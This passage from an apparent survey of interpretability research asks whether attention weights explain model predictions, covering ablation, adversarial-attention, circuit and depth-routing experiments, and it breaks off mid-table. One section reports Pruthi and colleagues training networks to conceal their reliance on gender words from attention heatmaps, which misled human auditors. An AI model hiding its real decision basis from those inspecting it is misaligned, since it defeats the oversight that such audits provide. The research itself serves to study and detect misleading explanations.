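Serrano and Smith avoid confusing positions with words because they make no claim about words. They took trained classifiers, removed one vector by setting its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and reran only the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the average would have shrunk towards zero, which would not have happened in training. Removing a vector also removed whatever the encoder had mixed into it.

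The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In the main experiments, the final attention layer assigned weights to sentences, each represented by one vector. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the largest weight from each text and, separately, a different sentence chosen at random, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Each row of the table gives the percentages of test texts for the classifiers with recurrent encoders.

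| Texts | Only removing the largest weight changes the class | Only removing the random weight changes it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

These results give some support to attention weights as explanations. On every dataset, removing the item with the largest weight changed the prediction more often than removing a random item, which served as the control. On IMDB, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the class for 14.4 per cent of texts, and removing a random sentence changed it for 3.6 per cent. When the sentence with the largest weight had the smaller effect on the output probabilities, its weight was usually only slightly larger than that of the random sentence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention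 Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarises these experiments as showing that removing items with little attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures, but the table does not support so strong a claim.

The problem is that in well over four texts out of five, neither removal changed the class (last column), even though an average Amazon review has only about four sentences and an average Yahoo question about six. Sentences whose weights differed by as much as 0.4 often differed very little in effect. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since when several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it. This fits the formula for removing a sentence from an average, in which removing even a heavily weighted vector changes little when the remaining vectors resemble it.

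Single removals rarely change the prediction, so Serrano and Smith removed vectors one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, an order by gradient, and an order by the product of gradient and weight. The gradient measures how much a slight increase in a vector's weight would raise the network's confidence in the class it predicted.

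The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but often needed clearly more than the other two. The experiment covered 16 models with encoders, some with attention on sentences and others with attention on individual words. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In every one of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

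The gradient should do well in this comparison because it can be positive or negative. An attention weight is always positive, so it cannot show whether a vector supports the chosen class or counts against it. A sentence of praise in a hostile review may have a large weight, even though removing it would make the negative verdict more secure. Only a linear layer and a softmax follow the attention in these models, so the gradient reflects how strongly each vector favours the chosen class. But it ignores how much weight the vector had, which may be why attention did better at choosing a single item. This test covered 24 models, including eight without an encoder. In 14 of them, removing the top item by gradient changed the class less often than removing the top item by attention. The top item by the product of gradient and weight did better than the top item by attention in all 24, which makes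 sense because a vector's contribution to the sum is its weight times its score.

Even with the better rankings, many vectors had to be removed before the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder and attention on words, texts commonly had over a hundred weights, most of them tiny. On some datasets, at least half of these texts kept their class until nearly all the vectors were removed. (These figures exclude texts whose class never changed.) Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation consisting of nearly every word in a review isn't much use, even if it is accurate.

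The results again depended on the encoder. Serrano and Smith also trained each classifier with a convolutional encoder, which mixes a word only with its immediate neighbours, and with no encoder. Among the models with attention on words, the class changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with none. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. On IMDB, removing the most heavily weighted word changed the class for 14.6 per cent of texts with a recurrent encoder, 17.5 per cent with a convolutional one and 27.9 per cent with none, according to their full tables. On Yahoo Answers, the share fell instead, from 9.3 to 7.2 to 6.5 per cent. The models without encoders were also a little less accurate, and Serrano and Smith think their decisions were more brittle in general,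 which would make any removal more likely to change them.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Neither pair claimed to have settled the question for other designs. Serrano and Smith noted that attention with several heads, or attention in lower layers, might behave differently. Much of the later literature has nevertheless applied the conclusion to transformers simply by citing their papers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes the adversarial-attention experiment when discussing how to interpret transformers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates it as the general point that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention.

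For a single head, it is easy to prove that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose the head's value vectors have 128 entries. Keeping its output fixed imposes 128 equations on the weights, and keeping their sum at one adds another. A prompt of more than 129 tokens has more weights than equations, and because the softmax makes every weight positive, the weights can always change slightly without becoming negative. Other weightings therefore give exactly the same output, and every later layer would compute the same thing. But nothing guarantees that these weightings look very different from the original. The proof also holds for every trained model, so it can't be used to distinguish a model whose heatmaps are misleading from one whose heatmaps are fine.

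Mixing is a more serious matter in a transformer than in the classifiers of 2019. There it happened once, in the encoder. In a transformer every attention layer mixes the positions again, and *In Transformer We Trust?* describes how this makes it increasingly difficult to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens. One remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights through the layers. It averages each layer's table of weights with the identity matrix, to allow for what a token keeps of itself in the residual stream, and multiplies the tables together:

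$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(\ell)} + I\bigr).$$

If the last token gives the full stop a weight of 0.8 in layer 2, and the full stop gave "Paris" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1, both weights are halved and this path adds $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ to the share of "Paris", even if the last token never attended to "Paris" directly. A related method treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema found this kind of flow correlates better with gradients and ablations than raw attention does. This would be expected if mixing is a large part of the problem. Both methods still use only the weights and ignore what the value vectors contain.

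In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) compared four ways of ranking the tokens in a text. They removed the highest-ranked tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. They tested four language models of seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Raw attention weights were the worst predictor of which removals would do damage. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector improved the ranking. The best ranking also took account of how closely the value vector lines up with the layer's output, and it counted a vector pointing the opposite way as highly as one pointing the same way. This resembles the 2019 finding that weight times gradient works better than weight alone. None of the four rankings was random, so the experiment does not show that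 raw attention is worthless. Cunningham and Cirone also exempted attention sinks from removal. These tokens, typically the first in a text, absorb a great deal of attention but add little to the output.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya changed attention weights, as Jain and Wallace had done, but in models that generate text. They note that the original debate was largely about classifiers. They targeted function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. These tokens seem to help small language models keep track of context, since adding commas at clause boundaries improved later predictions. If the help came through the attention these tokens receive, giving them more should help further. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens in every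 head and layer, and confirmed in two of the models that the average weight on them rose, by 16 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with one billion parameters. They seemed to get worse in a Llama model with three billion, and in a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get. Their experiment is a milder version of Jain and Wallace's 2019 test, which moved nearly all the weight in a text to other words. In Dangal and Shakya's experiment, the average weight on a function token rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014. A change that small might not alter the predictions even of a model that depends heavily on its attention weights. Dangal and Shakya also measured the increase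 only between tokens five positions apart, but looked for its effects at distances of 40 to 90.

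## The view that weights explain some models and not others

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace later in 2019, after retraining the same kind of recurrent classifier on six of the same tasks. They accepted that attention weights agree poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from swapping one set of weights for another. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the person asking means by an explanation and on whether the network needs its attention weights for the task.

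One of their two arguments is that a trained attention layer computes the weights, and that this layer was trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace had instead treated the weights as independent numbers and searched for replacements one text at a time. To show that a network could just as well have attended to "was" in this review, someone would have to produce a network that does so and still handles all the other texts.

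This objection is sound against the claim that the alternative heatmap explains the same network equally well, but it is weaker against the shuffling experiment as an intervention. Every ablation puts a network into a state it would not have reached by itself, and the usual worry is that the output changes only because that state is unusual. This worry has little bearing on most of Jain and Wallace's shuffles, since they hardly changed the output.

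The other argument is that attention provides *an* explanation, the weighting the network actually used, but not necessarily the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that yes-or-no classifiers leave unusual freedom to vary the weights. Shuffling the weights changed the output considerably more when a network had to choose an answer from a CNN article than it did in these classifiers.

Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise Jain's reply in their joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that the attention layer as a whole matters more than any single heatmap, but asked why, in that case, researchers print heatmaps for a handful of examples.

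### Whether the task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter first retrained each classifier with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. The table gives the F1 scores for the positive class.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
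| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last two tasks the learned weights add almost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace had found the weakest agreement between weights and gradients on the hockey and baseball posts, so part of their evidence came from a task where attention hardly helps.

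However, this test compares two separately trained networks, and the encoder in the one with equal weights can learn to make up for the missing attention. The result therefore shows whether attention helps this design on this task, but not whether a network that did learn attention weights relies on them. It is still a useful screening test because it requires only one more training run and can show readers of a news classifier's heatmap that the task can be done about as well without learned attention.

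### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different attention weights because training started from different random numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in these numbers and measured how much their attention weights differed from the original network's. On SST the weights stayed surprisingly similar. On hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis they varied a good deal, so Jain and Wallace's success in finding very different weights for the same records is less impressive.

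The same variation can count against attention. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge that if ordinary retraining changes the heatmap but not the prediction, one may conclude that the heatmap is a poor guide to how the network made the prediction. This kind of reasoning assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They take no position on whether the assumption is sound, and it is easy to doubt. One network might classify a film review as negative because it contains "waste of time", and another because the reviewer thought of leaving the theatre. Their heatmaps would differ, but each could accurately show how its own network made the prediction.

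### Lending the weights to a simpler network

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that the recurrent network had computed for each text and gave them to a simpler network, which used them in both training and testing. The simpler network is essentially the averaging network from Jain and Wallace's experiments, in which each vector depends on only one word. It should do well if the weights fall on informative words.

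| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| A recurrent network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| For comparison: always answering "positive" | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

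The scores are again F1, and the last row follows from the number of positive texts in each test set. On all four tasks, the simple network scored higher with the recurrent network's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The gain is tiny on SST and very large on Diabetes. With the recurrent network's weights, the simple network also came close to the full recurrent network, which scored 0.775 on Diabetes and 0.902 on IMDB. The weights are not arbitrary, since they clearly carry usable information about which words matter for the task.

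The recurrent network may not have used them in that way. Suppose a review calls the trailer brilliant and the film dull. The encoder might detect that the reviewer disliked the film, and the attention layer might then put most of its weight on "dull". The simple network, which receives little except "dull", classifies the review correctly. But in the recurrent network, the vectors at every position might already contain the verdict, so it would make no difference where the weight fell.

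Like a probe, the test trains a second model on numbers copied from the first, so it supports decodability on the ladder of claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the weights as encoding a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent". A person who underlined the important words in each review might guide the simple network just as well, but the underlining would not explain how the recurrent network works.

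### A network trained to attend elsewhere

The fourth test meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own demand for a complete network that produces the alternative weights. They trained a new network, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original network, $b$, while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \operatorname{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

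TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new attention weights $\alpha_a$ are from the old ones $\alpha_b$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a larger reward for weights that differ from the old ones. When $\lambda$ was zero, only the predictions had to match, and the new weights ended up close to the old ones, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.04 to 0.10.

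When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed networks harder to differ from the original in their attention, they found one on every task that classified about as well as the original, with weights at an average JSD above 0.4 from the original's (the maximum is about 0.69). On IMDB, the distance reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, however, F1 dropped to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace were right that such weights exist but greatly exaggerated how easily a network can produce them. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier search had moved all the weight to one word, while the trained network still spread its weight over several. This criticism is fair, but on IMDB and SST the new experiment also repairs the main weakness in Jain and Wallace's case, because a trained attention layer computes the alternative weights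 for every text and the predictions get only slightly worse.

The fourth row of the table above shows how these weights performed as guides. On SST and IMDB they did much worse than equal weights, and hardly better, if at all, than always answering "positive". The Diabetes result is harder to interpret, because the network that supplied those weights had itself fallen to 0.690. IMDB is the clearest case, because the network that supplied the weights scored 0.905 even though the words it weighted most are nearly useless by themselves. The vectors at those positions must therefore hold information from elsewhere in the review, so it would be wrong to read the heatmap as a list of the words the network relied on. The original network's weights did not fail in this way, so the guide test can at least detect a heatmap that highlights uninformative words.

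On Anemia, the alternative weights guided the simple network as well as the original ones did (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which most records are positive and positive records tend to contain a few indicative words. This makes it hard for a network to move its attention elsewhere without losing accuracy, so the alternative weights stayed closer to the original ones, at a distance of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks.

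This can hardly be the whole explanation. On IMDB, a distance of 0.615 lowered F1 by 0.205, and it would be odd if a slightly smaller distance had no effect. The Anemia records average 2,188 tokens, so they may mention the same facts several times, and the new network may have moved its weight from one informative passage to another. Comparing the most heavily weighted words in the two networks would show whether this happened. Wiegreffe and Pinter had written that truly alternative weights should be equally useful as guides, and Anemia has such weights by that standard. Two very different heatmaps accompany the same predictions and are equally informative about the task, so each might be an explanation, but neither can be called the only one.

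### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Some researchers mean a plausible story about a decision, one that people find convincing. A rival story does not count against such an explanation, but testing whether it is convincing requires asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Others mean a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the existence of other weightings matters for faithfulness, and that their own results should make anyone cautious about looking for one true account of a network in its attention weights.

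An explanation can have either quality without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system works that way, the explanation is faithful but not at all plausible, and its designers badly need to know. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached it. They consider this possibly the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on the explanation.

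Asking people to rate explanations does not solve the problem, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not solve it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap was false.

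Jacovi and Goldberg also think that critics of attention have set a standard no method can meet. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with noting that faithfulness depends on the model and task. This is the most defensible form of the conditional view, but it needs a scale for faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg leave for others to develop. The four tests of 2019 do not provide one, because they measure different things and nobody has established, for example, how large a drop in F1 makes a heatmap trustworthy.

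### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter that weights a network never produces are weak evidence against the weights it does produce. They therefore trained networks to hide their reliance on particular words. To the usual training loss they added the penalty

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Bigr),$$

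where $I$ is the set of words that should receive no attention. The penalty is zero if these words have no weight, $0.69\lambda$ if they have half of it and $4.6\lambda$ if they have 99 per cent.

In the first task, the network had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that words such as "she" and "Mr" would help the network distinguish the two professions. In the second, it had to identify a person's gender in texts labelled by the pronouns they contained. In the third, it had to classify a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and all the words in the review were forbidden. The table gives percentages for networks with a BiLSTM encoder and $\lambda = 0.1$.

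| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: weight on the words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: weight on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Review plus distractor | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |

In the first two tasks, the weight on the forbidden words fell almost to zero without reducing accuracy. The networks must still have been using those words, because they would have done worse without them. The third task is the exception, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the BiLSTM was too small to combine high accuracy with low weight on the forbidden words. BERT, a larger transformer, kept its accuracy above 90 per cent on that task while its weight on the review fell to almost nothing.

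Pruthi and colleagues also found how the networks did this. When they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero in the trained BiLSTM, it still identified over 99 per cent of genders correctly, because the encoder had copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a network without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent, because it cannot copy information in this way. It had instead lengthened the vectors of the forbidden words. A vector that becomes a hundred times as long contributes as much with a weight of 0.01 as it did before with a weight of 1.

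The word alignments that first gave attention its reputation were just as easy to disturb. A network trained to swap neighbouring items in a sequence normally placed 94.5 per cent of its weight on the correct source item. After training with a stronger penalty, it placed 0.03 per cent there and still got 99.8 per cent of the items right. English-to-German translation got worse by more than this, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

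Pruthi and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps misled people by showing three graduate students heatmaps of 50 biographies from each of three networks and asking whether gender had influenced each prediction. All three networks relied on gender, but the students thought it had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions with ordinary attention and none of those with manipulated attention. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated heatmaps at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Heatmaps from a network trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also concealed the influence of gender, but most of the weight was on one meaningless word, and the students gave them the lowest possible rating, 1.00. The students agreed almost perfectly, although three is a very small sample.

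None of this shows that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps. The ordinarily trained surgeon classifier put half its weight on gender words, and its heatmaps would rightly have made an auditor suspicious. But to rely on a heatmap, the auditor would need to know how the network was trained. The heatmap doesn't show this, and a company with something to hide has a strong incentive to misreport it.

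### After the exchange

Jain, Pinter, Wiegreffe and Wallace, who had been opponents in 2019, worked together on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They agree that heatmaps over words are misleading when each vector may contain information from the whole text, so they use attention only to select words. One network reads the text, and its attention weights or gradients determine which words to keep. A separate network, trained only on such extracts, then makes the prediction. When attention selected 30 per cent of each film review, the second network scored an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a network that read everything. On SST, the score was 0.81 with 20 per cent of each sentence, compared with 0.90 with full sentences.

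The extract always contains every word the second network received, even if the first network's attention weights are unfaithful. Jain and colleagues admit that this does not show why the first network selected those words or how the second used them.

Others drew more sceptical conclusions. Grimsley (2020) argues from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, though they may still support non-causal ones. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reviews the conflicting tests and finds no guarantee that attention explains a model on a task where nobody has checked it. Jain and Wiegreffe expressed a similar view in a joint talk the same year, saying that attention in recurrent networks can give faithful explanations under certain conditions, but that no answer fits all cases.

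Jain and Wiegreffe were less hopeful about transformers. The 2019 classifiers produced one set of attention weights per text. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces about 160,000 sets. They think attention is no longer very useful for explaining single predictions of such models, but is still important for studying their general mechanisms.

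An experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little an average over so many heads may reveal. Language models were told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word's average share of attention was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The averages therefore could not distinguish failure from success, but they could have hidden a difference confined to a few heads. In Pruthi and colleagues' ordinary BERT classifier, gender words received 13.9 per cent of the attention on average, but 99.7 per cent in the head that attended to them most.

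## The view that weights are hypotheses for interventions to test

Some researchers use routing weights only to decide which heads, experts or layers to test, and then intervene to find out whether the model relies on them. For example, a head that gives 99.7 per cent of its attention to gender words is an obvious candidate for ablation, whether or not heatmaps count as explanations. Javadov, writing about depth routing, calls summaries of the weights "candidate hypotheses" and denies that they are by themselves evidence of a mechanism.

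Using weights to choose which interventions to try can save work. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has almost 1.3 million pairs of heads, too many to ablate pair by pair, so even an unreliable hint about where to begin helps. But this approach works only if sources with a large effect usually have enough weight for somebody to notice them, and if an intervention gives clearer evidence than the weights did.

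### Where a head looks and what it writes

Research on circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, often proceeds from weights to interventions. It relies on the distinction that Elhage and colleagues drew between where a head looks and what it writes. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that compute queries and keys, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ (before scaling) and the contribution of token $j$ to the head's output are

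$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j .$$

The pair of matrices on the left, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the pair on the right, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what it outputs. Nothing in the OV circuit affects the head's own heatmap. Flipping the sign of every number in $W_O$ would leave that heatmap the same but reverse every contribution the head makes, so a head that had directly raised the probability of a word would now lower it.

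Head H from the ladder of claims attends to the earlier "cloud" when the model has read "river stone apple cloud. river stone apple". The heatmap doesn't show how H finds "cloud", since the query comes from "apple" and the two words have nothing obvious in common. Elhage and colleagues found that in small transformers such heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each word to the next position. The vector at "cloud" therefore records that the previous word was "apple". H's query matches that record, and H's OV circuit copies "cloud" to the output.

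*Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on this work, distinguishes two ways a later head can use what an earlier head wrote. The earlier head's output can affect where the later head attends, or the later head can pass it on as content. H's heatmap from the normal run is compatible with either hypothesis, but an experiment can separate them. Suppose that ablating the earlier head stops the model from answering "cloud". The researcher then repeats the ablation while holding H's attention weights at their values from the normal run. If the model answers "cloud" again, the earlier head mattered because it steered H's attention.

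Researchers have also begun to explain the attention weights themselves. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this using interactions between features. The score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of features. For H, the largest term might come from the pair "this word is *apple*" and "the previous word was *apple*". That would explain why H attends to "cloud", but not how H affects the answer.

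### Evidence that fits more than one mechanism

The result of an intervention can also fit several hypotheses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, which applies Pearl's ladder to language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often patch a group of components, see the model's behaviour change, and report that they have found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that changing these components is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model needs them or that no other group would have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring the components in a corrupted run and corrupting them in a normal one, though they don't think this rules out every rival hypothesis.

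Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as asserting something on a higher rung than the method reaches, for instance when a paper calls a patching result "the circuit". They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they assigned everyday verbs such as "encodes" to rungs.

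*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from latent reasoning models, which work on a problem by feeding internal vectors back into themselves instead of writing out steps in words. Earlier researchers had examined one such model, Coconut, on puzzles that require following links through a graph. Its fed-back vectors, known as latent thoughts, first favoured several possible next steps and then concentrated on those that lead to the goal, which looked like a systematic search. Others had found the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in the latent thoughts of a model called CODI, as if it were using them as scratch paper.

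Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in a control model that could not have the proposed mechanism. It was trained on the same curriculum as Coconut, but had learned filler tokens where Coconut feeds back its own vectors. The control showed the search pattern as well as Coconut did, and intermediate results appeared at its filler positions more often than in CODI's thoughts. So neither pattern is evidence that a model reasons by feeding vectors back. The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the control's filler tokens, and measured accuracy in per cent.

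| Model | Graph puzzles, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Removing the thoughts made practically no difference to Coconut on the graph puzzles, where the search pattern is clear, but it lowered accuracy on arithmetic by 28 percentage points. With the altered curriculum, removing the thoughts raised accuracy on arithmetic, so a component can have a considerable effect by making a model less accurate.

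The removal did not prove that the latent thoughts had no effect on answers to the graph puzzles. Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in these thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Strong amplification changed the answers of both Coconut and the control significantly more often than the same amplification of random directions. Aswal and colleagues therefore describe influence as a matter of degree. They also warn that interventions can push a model into unusual states and that several mechanisms could still explain their results.

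Most of this evidence concerns hidden vectors in small models, not routing weights. But researchers can easily adapt the control to routing weights by computing the same summary in a model that lacks the supposed mechanism. Javadov built such a control for depth routing.

### Two models with visible depth weights

Javadov (June 2026) studies Block Attention Residuals, the form of depth routing that places weights on blocks of layers. The weights apply to the token's embedding, one vector for each completed block, and a partial sum for the block in progress. The model computes new weights twice in every layer, once before attention and once before the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Kimi Team, who designed the method, found that about eight blocks give most of the benefit of weighting every layer individually, and that the block version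 matches the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Larger models have adopted the block version. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a block spans four transformer layers.

Kimi Team also inferred roles from a heatmap of average weights. In a model with 16 layers, the embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially before attention, while the MLPs drew more on recent layers. Kimi Team considered this consistent with attention routing information across layers and MLPs working locally. Javadov tested hypotheses of this kind, but in different models.

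The two models in the study each have 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and come from a public codebase that Luo and Cai (2025) describe in *Open Attention Residuals*. (The year is presumably wrong, since the codebase implements a design from March 2026.) One model was trained from scratch and learned its depth weights together with its other parameters. The other is an ordinary transformer that never learned depth weights. Javadov loaded it into the same code, which gives it fixed ones.

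Both models answered 200 short retrieval questions. Each prompt paired two to four names with words, for example Alice with "river" and Bob with "red", and the correct answer was the word paired with a given name. Javadov compared the log-probabilities of four possible answers and counted a question as solved if the correct one had the highest. The wrapped model solved 56 per cent and the trained model 54 per cent. Random guessing would solve 25 per cent, but the wrong options came from the same prompt where possible, so a model that only recognised which words had appeared and guessed among them would solve about 36 per cent.

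Javadov sorted the sources into four families: the embedding, the current block (the partial sum), the previous block (the last completed one) and all older blocks. Javadov then masked one family at a time and rescaled the remaining weights, either throughout the network, only before attention, or only before the MLP. The effect was measured as the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

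### A control with no learned routing

Anyone can work out the wrapped model's weights on paper. A source's score is normally the product of the learned vector $w_l$ and the rescaled source, and the current block also receives a constant $b$. In the wrapped model, every $w_l$ is zero and $b$ is 3, so the current block scores 3 and every other source scores 0. With $S$ sources, the softmax gives

$$\alpha_{\text{current}} = \frac{e^{b}}{S-1+e^{b}}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{S-1+e^{b}}, \qquad e^3 \approx 20.1.$$

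The first four layers have two sources, the embedding and the current block. Every further group of four layers adds one, up to eight.

| Number of sources $S$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the current block | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.742 |

Each value applies to the same number of layers, so the current block's routing mass should be the plain average of the row, 0.840. Javadov measured 0.840 both before attention and before the MLPs.

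The formula also reproduces the other three measurements: 0.042 for the embedding, 0.035 for the previous block and 0.083 for the older blocks. Wherever both exist, each older block has exactly the same weight as the previous block. The older blocks' total is larger only because there are up to five of them, but a chart of these numbers might suggest that the model weights each older block more heavily than the previous one.

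Routing weights and masking effects agree quite well in this model. Masking the current block reduced accuracy from 56 to 30.5 per cent and the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24 nats, while masking any other family changed the log-probability by at most 0.02. An ablation test of the largest weight would have confirmed that it mattered. Yet the model learned nothing about routing. It learned to read the ordinary residual stream, which the fixed weights happen to approximate. A match between weights and effects is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to route information.

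Even here the match is imperfect. The current block has a mass of 0.840 both before attention and before the MLPs, but masking it raised the loss by 2.64 nats in the first case and 8.82 in the second. The same weight can evidently matter much more to one part of a layer than to another.

The control's weights are also easier to recognize as misleading than those in most real cases, because they are identical for every prompt. A researcher could discover this by comparing two prompts, without any intervention, but not from an average over prompts.

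### What the trained model relies on

The trained model's weights do depend on the input. The table lists its eight families (combinations of source and destination) in order of routing mass. The middle column gives the mass each family would have if every source had the same weight, calculated from the number of sources in each layer.

| Source and destination | Routing mass | Mass if all weights were equal | Drop when masked (nats) |
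|---|---|---|---|
| Current block to MLP | 0.603 | 0.245 | 1.25 |
| Older blocks to attention | 0.368 | 0.335 | 1.89 |
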